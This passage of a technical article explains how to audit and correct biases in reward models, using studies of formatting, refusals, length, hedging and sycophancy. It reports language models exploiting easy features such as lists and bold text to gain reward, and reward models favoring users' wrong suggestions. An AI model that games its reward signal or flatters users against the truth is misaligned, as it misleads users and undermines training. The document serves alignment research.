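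The experiment is close to a worst case. The added pairs differed only in format, so format was the only thing the reward model could learn from them, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. In real data, the responses in a biased pair usually differ in other ways too. The percentages show how often the reward model preferred the format, not by how much, and even a tiny bonus decides the comparison when two responses are otherwise identical.

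Training a language model can amplify the effect of a tiny bonus. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used these reward models to train versions of Llama 3, and the trained models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new responses from the model throughout training. One round of this approach on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass over 60,000, and later rounds added more. The researchers think this happens because a language model can add a list more easily than it can improve its content. Auditors should therefore prioritize biases toward features that a model can produce easily, such as headings, compliments and a confident tone.

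### Changing the labels or the pairs

Relabeling suits cases where annotators clearly chose against the criterion. Movva and colleagues tried it on LMArena by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In most of these pairs, one response refused a request and the other fulfilled it with content the researchers considered unsafe. They then trained a reward model on the relabeled data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on other subjects, including math and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

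The original 8.9% is far below chance, so that reward model had learned to prefer the unsafe answer. The corrected model still failed more than half the questions. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model and did not train a language model with it to see whether responses became safer.

Relabeling replaces what people chose with what the auditor thinks they should have chosen, and some of these cases are debatable. In one published example, a user wanted an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, with hints that she had eaten the other passengers. The chosen response was a dark comedy and the rejected one was a refusal. Many readers would agree with the voter. An auditor should have people read the selected pairs and set each label to the response they judge better. Reversing every label automatically would turn the few correct ones into errors. The auditor should then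 test the model trained on the new labels with harmless requests that sound dangerous, in case it has learned to favor all refusals.

The same 1,000 changes also affected model rankings. LMArena ranks models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of comparisons. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The choice of what counts as a bias can therefore change which model appears to be better, although the shifts would be smaller in a calculation with more votes per model.

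Removing pairs is simpler and avoids inventing labels. It works well for faulty records or a rare problem, but common features appear in too much of the data. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their dataset. The second row of this table shows the result, and the third shows an alternative described below. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, without the pairs that differ in these formats:

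| Correction | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| delete the pairs | 49% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| separate format score | 50.5% | 53% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but made the reward model worse at everything else. The researchers attribute the decline to the smaller dataset. Training on a random 43% of the pairs would test that explanation. The decline could instead come from which pairs were deleted, because well-organized answers may also have been the most informative ones.

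Collecting new pairs is the best remedy for the sustainability case. The developer could write prompts that ask for environmentally friendly products and obtain one response that addresses the request and one that ignores it. Because a reward model's input includes the prompt, the model can learn from these pairs to favor mentions of sustainability when the user asks for them. The instructions for generating the responses should name the feature to vary and require both responses to stay on topic. A general request for diverse values may produce more of the digressions that caused the problem. New labels cost money, and annotators who share the old bias will repeat it.

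### Correcting the reward model

A developer who cannot change the data can change what the reward model learns from it. In the third row of the table, the reward model gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for format. Their sum has to predict the labels. An extra penalty during training pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero, while encouraging the format score to track it. The developer then uses only the quality score. (One sentence in *From Lists to Emojis* has the researchers keeping the format score, which contradicts the method's purpose and appears to be a slip.)

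This method kept nearly all of the reward model's accuracy, but it only works for features that a program can count. Rare features also caused problems. When the penalty covered only bold text, accuracy on chat questions fell to 84.2% until the researchers skipped the penalty for batches with no bold text. The method also assumes that formatting should never be correlated with quality, although a list is better for a recipe.

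Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. For length, they take correct answers to math problems and longer versions of the same answers, and average the reward model's internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activation h of every new response before the model computes its score:

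h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1 the removal is complete. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h_new would be (0, 4).

After developers curated training data to stop reward models from favoring long answers, some of the newer models favored short ones, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced errors from favoring either long or short answers. It also reduced a bias against hedging, which had lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty.

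Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterward, depending on the correction. The statistical test was designed to rule out a loss of five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a fairly serious decline could still have passed.

Removing a direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues checked whether each reward model favored high-confidence statements when it could identify the right answer. Full removal raised the correlation between favoring confidence and identifying the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, half-strength removal left the correlation almost unchanged.

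The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers used questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favored the user's wrong answer 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not lower this rate without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this difficulty by constraining sycophancy's weight, but only because their reward scores sycophancy separately.

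### Editing the criteria in words

Sodhi and colleagues' method, Argo, expresses a reward model's preferences as a list of criteria, from which a developer could delete the bad ones. A language model writes a set of criteria, an LLM judge applies it to pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning favors the sets that lead the judge to agree most with the reward model. The resulting criteria were about 76% accurate on new pairs from ordinary users, compared with about 64% for criteria fitted directly to the users' labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the labels, but it may also smooth out minority preferences.

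A developer could delete "even if minor inaccuracies" from the list and train a language model with a judge that uses the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested this and say it is unclear whether such edits reliably change the trained model. The list also doesn't predict about a quarter of the reward model's choices, so a deleted preference might still affect those.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people edit a model of their own preferences. A participant made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, the program displayed three inferences in words, for example that the participant likes emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. This table gives the effect of the edits on accuracy in predicting other choices,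 in percentage points:

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Participants preferred the edited summary of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where editing did not improve accuracy. An annotator's approval is therefore weak evidence that a description is right. The researchers also applied their method to language model responses, but without participants. The named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between those responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of editing improves a dataset of preference labels.

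### What the audit report should record

An audit report should give enough detail for another person to repeat the audit and to disagree with its decisions. Movva and colleagues' appendices are a good model for making an audit repeatable. They list the dataset releases, filtering steps, settings and full prompts, and include a table of every feature with an acceptable description, even those with no detectable effect. The report should also include each description's fidelity, the uncertainty of each estimate and the versions of all models used.

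Code and data also matter, because written accounts contain errors. The share of annotators' explanations that matched a WIMHF feature is 60.4% in the paper's text but 59.9% in a figure caption. The contradictory filtering step mentioned earlier could change which pairs the audit included. Wojtowicz and colleagues also registered their hypotheses publicly before running their experiments, so readers can tell which tests they planned.

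Each finding needs a record that separates the measurement from its interpretation. For the sustainability case it might look like this, with the last three rows as an auditor could fill them in:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | emphasizes sustainability and eco-friendly options |
| Data | Community Alignment, filtered version |
| How often responses differ | 13% of pairs |
| Win-rate change | −34 points, with length held constant |
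| Significance threshold | p < 0.0016, corrected for 31 features |
| Differences between annotators | spread of 0.22 around a mean slope of −0.28; varies with politics and country |
| Interpretation | annotators penalized an irrelevant subject |
| Evidence against it | the remote-work example; the political differences |
| Decision | keep the labels and collect pairs in which users ask about sustainability |

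The record should also state who made the decision, the criterion they applied and any objections. If the auditor changes labels, the file should keep each original label beside the new one, with the reason for the change, so that someone who disagrees can undo it. The report should give results before and after the correction, including a test for the opposite bias. After correcting a bias toward long answers, for example, the auditor should check whether the new reward model prefers short wrong answers to long correct ones.
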